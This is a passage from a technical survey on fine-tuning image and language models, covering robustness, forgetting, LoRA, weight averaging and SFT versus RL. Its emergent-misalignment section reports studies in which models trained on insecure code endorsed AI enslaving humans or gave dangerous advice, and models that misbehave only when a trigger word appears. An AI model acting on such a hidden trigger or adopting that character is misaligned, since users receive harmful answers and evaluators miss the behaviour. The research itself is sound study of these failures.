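where A has only r columns and B only r rows. The correction can therefore change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. In the ViT-B/16 experiments by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, r was 64, and LoRA trained 8.7 million numbers instead of 85.5 million.

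LoRA limits the rank of the change to a weight matrix but not the size of the change. In the earlier two-dimensional example of feature distortion, the pretrained feature had two weights, b₁ and b₂, which form a matrix with a single row. Any change to such a matrix has rank at most one, so LoRA could make the same harmful change as full fine-tuning. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether LoRA improves robustness.

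A simpler method, random masking, trains a random 10% of the weights and freezes the rest. GMixout (Aminbeidokhti et al.) trains a random 10% for a while, adds the result to a running average of the network's weights, and then picks another 10%.

### Three datasets compared

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested these methods on ViT-B/16. Each cell gives the target score, then the score on shifted data. For DomainNet, the target data are photographs, and the shifted data are clip art, sketches and paintings. For the wildlife cameras, the shifted data come from new cameras, and the score is an F1 average that counts rare species as much as common ones.

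| Method | ImageNet | DomainNet | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 / 59.1 | 86.1 / 65.8 | 11.5 / 12.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7 / 56.5 | 91.7 / 61.4 | 46.5 / 36.4 |
| Soup of five models | 84.4 / 60.0 | 92.2 / 65.0 | 46.8 / 37.6 |
| LoRA | 83.7 / 59.9 | 90.6 / 67.1 | 49.7 / 35.9 |
| Random masking | 83.2 / 60.5 | 91.5 / 67.3 | 47.9 / 35.2 |
| GMixout | 82.8 / 60.7 | 90.9 / 67.7 | 51.8 / 38.4 |
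| Full fine-tuning, then WiSE-FT (α = 0.5) | not reported | 92.0 / 68.9 | 38.6 / 31.1 |

The soup beat full fine-tuning on both measures in all three datasets, but took five times as much training. LoRA kept more robustness than full fine-tuning on ImageNet without losing target accuracy, and on DomainNet it beat the zero-shot model on both measures. Random masking did about as well as LoRA, which suggests that limiting the update can work even without the low-rank form.

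On DomainNet, averaging an ordinary fine-tuned model with the zero-shot one (last row) gave higher accuracy on both photographs and the other styles than GMixout, which the paper presents as the best method. With sketches as the target, the averaged model scored 80.4% on sketches and 75.2% on the other styles, compared with 76.2% and 75.0% for GMixout and 76.0% and 72.0% for LoRA.

On the wildlife cameras, however, averaging lowered both scores. The zero-shot model scored only 11.5 there, so averaging mixed the fine-tuned model with one that was nearly useless for the task. Morelli and colleagues got almost the same result with half-and-half averaging of ViT-B/16, which scored 38.6 on the target and 30.8 on new cameras. But Wortsman and colleagues had found that averaging raised performance on new cameras by 6.2 points and lowered target performance by at most 0.3. Their use of the larger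 ViT-L may explain the difference, but nobody has tested model size separately from the other training choices.

Of LoRA, GMixout and random masking, LoRA forgot the least but had the lowest accuracy on shifted ImageNet data. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it averaged 71.4% on five unrelated tasks, compared with 69.7% for GMixout and 67.7% for random masking. The original CLIP averaged 75.4%.

### Keeping the pretraining objective

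CLIP is pretrained to match images with captions, but standard fine-tuning trains it as an ordinary classifier. *FLYP*, short for "finetune like you pretrain", keeps the matching task. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and trains both the image and text encoders to match images with the right captions.

FLYP's results are mixed. In figures that Morelli and colleagues took from an earlier paper, switching from ordinary fine-tuning to FLYP raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 81.3% to 82.6% on ImageNet and from 59.1% to 60.6% on average across four shifts. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that FLYP averaged 63.7% on unfamiliar styles in DomainNet, above full fine-tuning (61.5%) but well below the zero-shot model (70.1%). On the wildlife cameras, FLYP was worse than full fine-tuning on both measures.

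Keeping the pretraining objective does not necessarily preserve old skills either. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet and tested it on eight other tasks. Average accuracy on those tasks was 59.3% for the original model, 57.2% after full fine-tuning and 54.4% after FLYP. With FLYP, accuracy at recognising car models fell from 51.5% to 33.7%, plausibly because its captions mention only ImageNet's classes, so training does nothing to preserve other distinctions in the text encoder.

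### Penalties on change

Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty can apply to different things:

- **Weights:** λ‖θ − θ₀‖², which grows with the distance the weights have moved.
- **Features:** λ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖², where φ(x) and φ₀(x) are the new and pretrained features of a training image x.
- **Outputs:** λ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖², where f(x) and f₀(x) are the new and pretrained scores for each class.

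Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, argue for penalising changes in a network's outputs rather than its weights, since two networks with similar weights can behave differently on new inputs. Because they have no images from unseen domains, they apply the penalty to randomly altered training images. They also add a consistency term that encourages the model to give the same answer before and after an image is altered. The table shows their results for two CLIP networks, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, with ImageNet accuracy first and average accuracy under shift second.

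| Method | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% / 59.4% | 59.8% / 43.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% / 54.1% | 76.2% / 41.6% |
| Weight penalty | 75.5% / 62.4% | 64.4% / 42.4% |
| Feature penalty | 81.4% / 60.5% | 76.4% / 41.7% |
| Output penalty and consistency | 83.3% / 63.0% | 76.9% / 46.3% |

The weight penalty improved robustness but lowered target accuracy. On ViT-B/16, the feature penalty recovered the lost robustness without reducing target accuracy, but on ResNet-50 it made almost no difference. The combined method was best throughout, only partly because it holds outputs fixed. On ViT-B/32, the consistency term alone, which does not use the pretrained model, raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 78.6% and accuracy under shift from 45.4% to 48.5%.

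A simplified theory shows how these penalties relate to weight averaging. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, solved the case where the image side of the model is a single linear layer. Let W₀ be its pretrained weights and W* the weights that best fit the target data. In directions where the target data do not vary, training leaves W₀ unchanged. In a direction where they do vary, the methods give:

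| Method | Learned weights |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | W* |
| Weight penalty | (λW₀ + sW*) / (λ + s) |
| Penalty on the layer's outputs | (λW₀ + W*) / (λ + 1) |
| WiSE-FT | (1 − α)W₀ + αW* |

Here s measures how much the target data vary in that direction. The last row, which is not in the paper but follows from the first, shows that WiSE-FT and the output penalty produce the same weights in this model when α = 1/(1 + λ). For example, a penalty with λ = 1 is equivalent to averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally. The weight penalty, by contrast, holds the model closest to W₀ in directions where the target data vary least. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' formula for the weight penalty leaves directions missing from the target data unchanged, as the other methods do, although they describe the penalty as blending every direction.

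The paper that introduces TRACER argues that a penalty tied to the pretrained model keeps the solution away from W* however long training lasts. TRACER instead ties the model to a weighted average of its states during training, and the paper proves that this method reaches W* in the directions where the target data vary. In the linear model, plain fine-tuning reaches the same endpoint, so the theorem cannot explain a gain in robustness. The gains the paper reports on three CLIP networks must come from something else, such as stopping training before it converges, or effects that a linear model leaves out. One such effect is feature distortion, which requires at least two layers that change together.

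Results from real networks are consistent with the link between averaging and penalties. Morelli and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks features down into recognisable concepts such as "ladder" or "red paint". Their method, SAE-FT, lets fine-tuning change the strength of concepts already active in an image but penalises activating new ones.

| Method (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | Average of four shifts | Pretrained concepts kept |
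|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 43% |
| Feature penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

The last three methods are within 0.2 points of each other under distribution shift, although they keep very different shares of the original concepts. Beyond a certain point, preserving more of these concepts evidently did little for robustness. It may do more to reduce forgetting, since SAE-FT averaged 87.8% on four other tasks, against 86.5% for WiSE-FT.

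### Which methods improve the trade-off

Training methods can bring models closer to the trade-off curve between accuracy on target data and accuracy on shifted data, but they cannot move the curve. A method succeeds if it improves both accuracies.

By this test, soups improved on full fine-tuning in every comparison above. WiSE-FT improved on it for ImageNet and DomainNet, where the zero-shot model was already good, but not for the wildlife-camera images with ViT-B/16. Feature penalties improved on it for CLIP's vision transformers. A lower learning rate and a weight penalty mostly selected a different point on the same trade-off between accuracy in the target domain and robustness to others. LoRA did one or the other depending on the dataset, and FLYP's gains were too inconsistent to count as a general improvement.

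A March 2026 comparison by Chopra and colleagues is less favourable to averaging. It includes TPGM and SPD, which restrict how far the weights can move during training.

| Method (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet | Average of three shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4% | 55.6% | 32.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.9% | 56.0% | 22.5% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2% | 56.1% | 32.6% |
| FLYP | 72.2% | 56.3% | 30.1% |
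| TPGM | 74.1% | 56.9% | 32.4% |
| SPD | 73.7% | 56.6% | 32.1% |

Compared with full fine-tuning, WiSE-FT lost 4.7 points on ImageNet and gained only 0.1 on the three shifts. The gain looks small partly because it excludes ImageNet-A, where WiSE-FT recovered 10 points. TPGM recovered almost as much and lost only 0.7 points on ImageNet.

The mixing weight α may also have been low. Chopra and colleagues report that full fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.38 of their original size, and WiSE-FT by 0.08. An averaged model is α times as far from the pretrained weights as the fine-tuned model used in the average. If WiSE-FT used that same fine-tuned model, α was about 0.2, which puts the result much closer to the zero-shot model than the usual 0.5 would. The loss of target accuracy would then be due more to the choice of α than to a weakness of the method.

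Small differences between methods also mean little when the fine-tuned baseline varies between papers. Three of these papers report nearly the same average accuracy for zero-shot ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's distribution shifts, between 59.1% and 59.5%. After full fine-tuning, they report 54.1%, 56.5% and 59.1%, even though the models with the lowest and highest averages have the same ImageNet accuracy, 81.3%. An unlucky choice of training settings can therefore make the baseline look 5 points less robust, and almost any new method look better by comparison.

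### Choosing the mixing weight without unseen data

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when the developer knows nothing about the new domain. For ViT-L, using the best α instead would have raised accuracy under shift only from 76.9% to 77.4%, and finding it would have required testing on the shifted images.

The default of α = 0.5 is less reliable when the pretrained model is poor at the task. On satellite images, where zero-shot ViT-B/16 was only about 20% accurate, Morelli and colleagues found that α = 0.5 gave 61.5% on the target and 40.3% on the worst group under shift, while the best value, 0.9, gave 69.2% and 42.1%. For the wildlife camera images, the best value was 0.8. Both values produce a model much closer to the fine-tuned one.

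A developer can detect this problem with target data alone, because trying different values of α requires no further training. One cautious rule would be to use the lowest α whose target accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best. For ViT-L on ImageNet, this rule would have allowed α = 0.5, which scored 86.8% against 87.1% for the best α. It would have ruled out α = 0.5 for ViT-B/16 on the wildlife cameras, where full fine-tuning scored about 8 points higher. None of these studies tested this rule, which limits only the loss of accuracy on the target.

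Data from a third domain or altered target images could stand in for the unseen domain. But performance on one shifted test set is a poor predictor of performance on another, as Boglioni and colleagues found for language models, so the best α for the stand-in may be wrong for the unseen domain.

Another option is to make the choice matter less. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, considers developers with 2 to 16 labelled images per class, too few to spare any for tuning. The method leaves the pretrained network frozen and trains several small add-on networks, called adapters, with randomly chosen settings. It then averages their outputs a(x) and adds them to the pretrained features x:

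new features = (x + r a(x)) / ‖x + r a(x)‖.

The ratio r plays the same role as α, since r = 0 leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Roschkowski found that the averaged adapters were more accurate and more robust than any single adapter, and much less sensitive to r.

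## Language models after training on a narrow domain

An image classifier does one job, so its domains differ mainly in their images. A language model accepts any text and can do many jobs, so each of its domains is a distribution over prompts and the right answers to them. Nobody can list all the domains in which people will use a language model. A hospital that fine-tunes one to calculate risk scores from patient notes also changes the same model that writes code, solves arithmetic problems and refuses dangerous requests.

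Forgetting and lost robustness need different tests, because a model can pass either test and fail the other. The hospital can detect forgetting, such as failure on arithmetic problems the model used to solve, by running the same benchmarks before and after training. To detect lost robustness, it has to test the model on new versions of the target task, such as notes from another hospital or prompts that replace an old formula with a new one.

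Because pretraining text covers so much of the web, papers on language models usually call a prompt unseen or out-of-distribution if the fine-tuning data contained nothing like it. This can make the two losses hard to tell apart. For instance, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, as an out-of-distribution benchmark, but a lower score there could simply mean the model has forgotten some science.

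### Large and small losses of general ability

Reported forgetting ranges from slight to severe. In *TARS* (2026), a small vision-language model learned to identify squirrels, damselflies, birds or crop pests, and its score on a general benchmark fell from 77.5% to between 75.5% and 76.8%. In *MemSFT* (2026), fine-tuning three Qwen3 models on biology data raised their biology scores by 32 to 38 points but cut their average on five general benchmarks by 13.5 to 31.4 points. One of these models lost 65 points on one benchmark but only 3 on another.

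A model's score can fall after fine-tuning without a loss of knowledge. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning lowered the average general benchmark score of four out of six models, by 10.9 points for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. Most of the loss came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. Training on answers from a different teacher model recovered about a third of the IFEval loss, so part of that loss came from copying the first teacher's style. Scores can also rise without a gain in knowledge. On another benchmark, the scoring software accepted only answers in one fixed phrase, and some models scored higher because they used that phrase more often.

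### A lower learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that much of the reported damage to general ability comes from training too aggressively. They study supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) of a given answer. Their main target tasks were MedCalc, which asks for a clinical score or dose calculated from a patient note, and ESCI, which asks whether a product is a match for a shopping query, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. They tested Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and usually measured general ability as the average score on instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

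For each run they kept the version with the best target score, as a developer would, and then measured general ability. These are the MedCalc results, with target accuracy first and general ability second:

| Model | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% / 62.0% | 54.6% / 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% / 78.4% | 57.8% / 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% / 67.3% | 55.1% / 26.6% |

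On average, the higher rate raised target accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. Gemma did worse on both measures at the higher rate, so its larger loss of general ability was clearly avoidable. The two Qwen models, however, were 3 to 5 points less accurate on the target at the lower rate.

The best learning rate depends on the task. When DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, was trained on 395,000 mathematics examples, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance between new and existing skills, while 5 × 10⁻⁷ limited how much mathematics it learned. Low rates also require longer training, since Gemma reached its best MedCalc score only around the twelfth pass through the data. The higher rate did less damage on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, perhaps because those tests require only short answers.

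### Why small steps might forget less

To explain the result, Lin and colleagues model each training step as moving the model's probabilities part of the way towards those of the target data:

log q_new = (1 − λ) log q + λ log p − constant,

where q is the model's probability for a token, p is its probability in the target data, and λ is the step size, which grows with the learning rate. For a fixed improvement Δ on the target, they prove that the increase in loss on general text is at most

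k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data.

The second term arises because each step does some damage in proportion to λ and some in proportion to λ². Two steps of 0.5 and ten steps of 0.1 cover the same distance, so the first kind of damage totals the same for both. The second kind totals 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the large steps and 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for the small ones.

The first term does not depend on λ, so the theorem allows for some forgetting however small the steps are. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the damage. Lowering this bound does not prove that the actual damage is smaller, so evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

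A second theorem shows that the largest step that keeps forgetting within a set limit is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens per example, meaning tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Training on explanations with 16 hard tokens would therefore need steps a quarter as large as training on labels with one. This fits the ESCI results, where a model trained only on labels tolerated the higher learning rate and a model trained on written reasoning did not.

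### Giving hard tokens less weight

The second theorem suggests reducing the influence of hard tokens. Lin and colleagues' method, token-adaptive loss reweighting or TALR, multiplies each token's loss by

w = p^(1/τ), with a minimum of 0.01,

where p is now the model's own probability for the correct token. If τ is 2, a token with a probability of 81% gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.1. The method recalculates the weights at every step, so a token counts for more as the model learns it. It also resets τ for each batch, using the median loss of the batch's examples. This adjustment matters a great deal. With τ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B reached only 21.7% on MedCalc at the higher learning rate, against 58.3% with the adjustment.

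The next table shows MedCalc results averaged over the three models, again with target accuracy first. FLOW weights whole examples and sets the weights once, before training.

| Method | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4% / 69.2% | 55.8% / 38.1% |
| Weight penalty | 50.6% / 69.7% | 55.5% / 39.5% |
| LoRA | 18.1% / 49.0% | 26.6% / 48.3% |
| Averaging with the original weights | 19.8% / 72.7% | 40.1% / 64.4% |
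| FLOW | 46.9% / 69.2% | 55.3% / 45.0% |
| TALR | 50.1% / 71.7% | 54.2% / 50.2% |

At the higher learning rate, TALR preserved 12 points more general ability than ordinary SFT and lost less than 2 points on the target. But ordinary SFT at the lower rate preserved 19 points more than that, with almost the same target accuracy. At the lower rate, TALR gained 2.5 points of general ability but lost 3.3 on the target, which is not a clear improvement. LoRA may have done poorly because it was trained at the same learning rates as the other methods, and it often needs higher ones than full fine-tuning.

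Lin and colleagues state that no method they tried, including their own, removes the trade-off. They lost access to their computers before they could test more datasets, and they did not test larger models. They also do not offer a rule for choosing the learning rate in advance.

A later comparison, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), also supports using a small learning rate but reports a larger loss of performance on the new domain. After ordinary fine-tuning on Galician, Qwen3-4B had an 89.0% win rate against the original model, counting ties as half a win, and its general scores fell by 14.3 points on average. With a small learning rate, the general scores fell by only 0.7 points, but the win rate dropped to 77.5%. TALR, the paper's loss-adaptive method, had the same win rate, and general scores fell by 0.9 points. For a second model, the small learning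 rate lowered the win rate by only 3 points, from 97.0% to 94.0%.

Other work also links forgetting to hard tokens, those to which the model assigns low probability. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that training on answers written by a language model harms other tasks less than training on the original human answers, and links this to the smaller number of hard tokens. Leaving hard tokens out of the loss gave similar protection. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes hard tokens where the model is uncertain what comes next from those where it confidently predicts something else. It attributes the damage to the second kind and gives those tokens less weight, so that the model can still learn from the first.

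### Examples or rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared RL with SFT in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions by compass point in training and by "left" and "right" in the test. Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images.

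| Test under the new rule | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Each prompt included the rule to apply, so a model that used the prompt could follow either rule, and the task did not make the collapse after SFT unavoidable.

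Chu and colleagues gave the model some SFT before starting RL, and found that RL needed it because SFT stabilised the format of the answers. The experiment therefore does not show that RL can replace SFT.

The collapse also seems to depend on how researchers write the SFT data. If every training prompt contains the same rule in the same words, a model can ignore the rule and still get every answer right. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) varied the instructions during training, which restored performance on new ones without reducing accuracy on the original task. Adding worked reasoning to the answers helped with harder problems, such as those with five cards instead of four. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's tests. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) reports that SFT and RL reach comparable mathematical ability when both use the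 same number of questions. Its theory, for a very simple model, still predicts that RL will do better on new kinds of prompt, because RL spreads probability over all the acceptable answers.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Chu and colleagues measured robustness, while Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured forgetting in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they tried dozens of settings with both SFT and RL, then compared the best old-task performance each method achieved at each level of new-task performance. As the new skill improved, old skills stayed almost unchanged with RL but declined with SFT, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

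What best predicted the forgetting was how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original model on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

E[ Σ π₀(y | x) log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ) ],

where π₀(y | x) and π(y | x) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer y on prompt x. The sum runs over all answers, and the average over prompts from the new task.

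A small network in the same study shows why SFT and RL might differ. It looks at a handwritten digit and must name any digit that is even if the picture is even, and odd if it is odd. Take a picture of a 4, with invented probabilities:

| | Original | Trained on its own correct answers | Trained on the label "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "4" | 60% | 72% | 4% |
| Answers "6" | 20% | 24% | 92% |
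| Answers "9" | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 96% | 96% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.18 | 1.64 |

Both trained models are right 96% of the time. A model that learns from its own correct answers trains on three 4s for every 6, so it keeps its original preference for 4. Supervised training on a dataset that happens to label the picture "6" reverses that preference, although the task doesn't require it.

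In the digit experiments, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would keep the digit network closest to its original answers. When trained on those labels with SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with RL, which is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the training algorithm.

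RL also differs from SFT in penalising wrong answers, but this doesn't seem to be why it forgets less. A version of RL that only rewarded correct answers preserved old skills about as well as the full method, while an offline method that penalised wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently reached the same conclusion. It found severe forgetting when SFT used only answers from the original model, and much less when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A developer can therefore get part of RL's benefit from this second form of SFT, which takes less compute than RL.

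Later work has questioned whether KL divergence is the underlying cause of forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), RL preserved old skills better than SFT even though its divergence was larger. The paper suggests that RL changed the model's outputs while leaving more of the internal mechanisms for the old task intact. Lin and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT and saw almost no benefit, though their penalty was weak. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why divergence on a new task would harm performance on old ones.

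The source of the training answers matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* used answers from Qwen3-32B to train a smaller Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model. Gemma forgot much more broadly than the Qwen3 model, plausibly because the answers were less like its own. SFT does not always do worse than RL, since the Qwen3 model trained by SFT beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond.

Another way to prevent forgetting is to include old examples in the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. SFT on new data alone drives the share of the old behaviour to zero, even though the model could represent both perfectly. This happens because each step moves the share towards the fraction of training examples that look like the old behaviour, and almost none do. Adding old examples prevents the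 collapse. So does an objective closer to RL, but in this analysis that objective explicitly includes the old behaviour, unlike plain SFT.

### LoRA in language models

LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to low-rank changes in the weights, long had a reputation for preserving a model's existing skills. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports that, in experiments on code and mathematics, LoRA learned less of the new domain than full fine-tuning did and forgot less of what the model could already do. This leaves open whether LoRA improves the trade-off between learning and forgetting or forgets less only because it learns less.

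Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tested this by varying the learning rate and saving models throughout training. For every LoRA model in their GPT-2 experiments, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The results for Llama-2-7B on mathematics were similar. Full fine-tuning did best when it used the same optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as pretraining. Liu and colleagues reproduced the 2024 result of Biderman and colleagues when they, too, kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task.

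Their theory suggests why low rank is no guarantee. After a small change Δ to the weights, the loss on the pretraining data rises by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where H measures how steeply that loss curves in each direction. A change of size 1 in a single direction with curvature 100 adds 50 to the loss. Changes of size 1 in ten directions with curvature 1 add only 5 in total, although they have a higher rank if each belongs to a different row and column of the weight matrix.

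In most other comparisons, too, LoRA forgets less when it learns less. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), LoRA and full fine-tuning each taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the answers to 168 questions from a general-knowledge test, and the model forgot 176 earlier answers with LoRA and 188 with full fine-tuning. On medical questions, LoRA forgot slightly more. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found comparable forgetting with the two methods. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older model, on several tasks in turn. LoRA cut forgetting from 19.9% to 0.6%, but its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

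LoRA may still be the best choice for a developer who lacks the resources for full fine-tuning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six parameter-efficient methods, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. It caused the most in one of the other three, which used an unusually high learning rate.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior as well as its skills. Even harmless training data can weaken earlier safety training, so the model refuses fewer dangerous requests. More surprisingly, models that researchers trained to do one bad thing sometimes behaved badly on unrelated tasks too.

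Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The same group had named the effect in an earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*.

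Three comparison models did not show similar behaviour:

- One trained on secure code, so programming data alone was not the cause.
- One trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests, so this is a different problem from weakened refusals.
- One trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that asked for it, for instance to teach a class.

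Betley and colleagues suggest, based on the last comparison, that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer. In their explanation, an assistant that hides a flaw from someone who asked for help seems to mean harm, and the model takes on that character in its other answers. The comparison also shows that a model can learn to write insecure code without the wider change if the training prompts give an innocent reason for the code.

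Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues produced it with number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, and others have used bad medical advice and reckless sports tips. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which a rank-one LoRA update was enough to produce the effect, another sign that a low-rank change can have broad effects. Models without any safety training show the effect too, so it cannot be only a failure of that training.

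### How common it is, and whether developers can avoid it

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 prompts. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to separate emergent misalignment from the general effects of fine-tuning. GPT-4o again showed emergent misalignment. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one of the two. Smaller models can also become misaligned, as in the experiments with financial and medical advice, so insecure code may be a weak trigger for them.

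Stopping training early often avoided misalignment while keeping most of the target skill. In the seven runs that became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version that did not behave significantly differently from the secure-code copy. On average, that version had learned 93% of the target skill. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% in one run and all of it in the other after only 8 of 40 steps, but one run of Qwen3-235B had learned only 75% by its last safe version. For GPT-4o, where they could not save intermediate versions, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the target performance.

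Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping. Their smaller Qwen model kept improving at the target task after misalignment began, so stopping before then would have meant losing some of that skill. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found no clearly better-behaved model with an equal or lower training loss. These findings are compatible with those of Schreiber and Goldstein, because a model stopped early usually has a higher training loss and may still do most of the task. But a model that looks safe on 240 prompts may not be safe on others. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

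Researchers have not settled why the effects of such narrow training spread to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how badly it will answer that question afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifts this activity in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated questions. Both results suggest that the spread follows structure already in the model, but they do not explain where that structure comes from.

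The reported rates of misaligned answers depend heavily on how researchers measure them. On 48 questions Betley and colleagues fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6%, not 20%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) notes that the rate for identical answers changes substantially with the judge model and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. A single rate also doesn't separate misconduct from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore scores eight kinds of misconduct separately, reports ability and refusals alongside them, and compares each model with one trained on matched harmless data.

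All the insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected, misbehaved more often when asked to answer in the style of computer code. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehave only when a particular word appears in the prompt, so a test without that word would miss the problem.

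## Separate models for separate domains, and models that adapt in use

The conflicts described so far arise when one model with fixed weights has to serve every domain and receives only the input. Hospital staff usually know which hospital produced a film, so they could run their own model or tell a shared model where the film comes from. In the earlier example, a lung shadow was right 80% of the time everywhere, and a corner marker was right 95% of the time at NIH and 30% at Indiana. A system that knows the hospital can follow the marker at NIH and the shadow at Indiana, scoring 95% at NIH and 80% at Indiana, which no fixed rule based on the two signs could do.

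If nobody records the hospital, the system has to recognise it from the image. Suppose it is right a fraction r of the time at each hospital, and that these errors are unrelated to the errors in the two signs. Its accuracy is then 80 + 15r percent at NIH and 30 + 50r percent at Indiana.

| Hospital recognised correctly | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 87.5% | 55.0% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 75.0% |
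| 99% | 94.9% | 79.5% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 80.0% |

Guessing puts the system back on the old trade-off line. Treating an Indiana film as one from NIH loses 50 points, while the reverse loses 15. The system should therefore follow the marker only when it estimates a chance above 50/65, or about 77%, that the film is from NIH.

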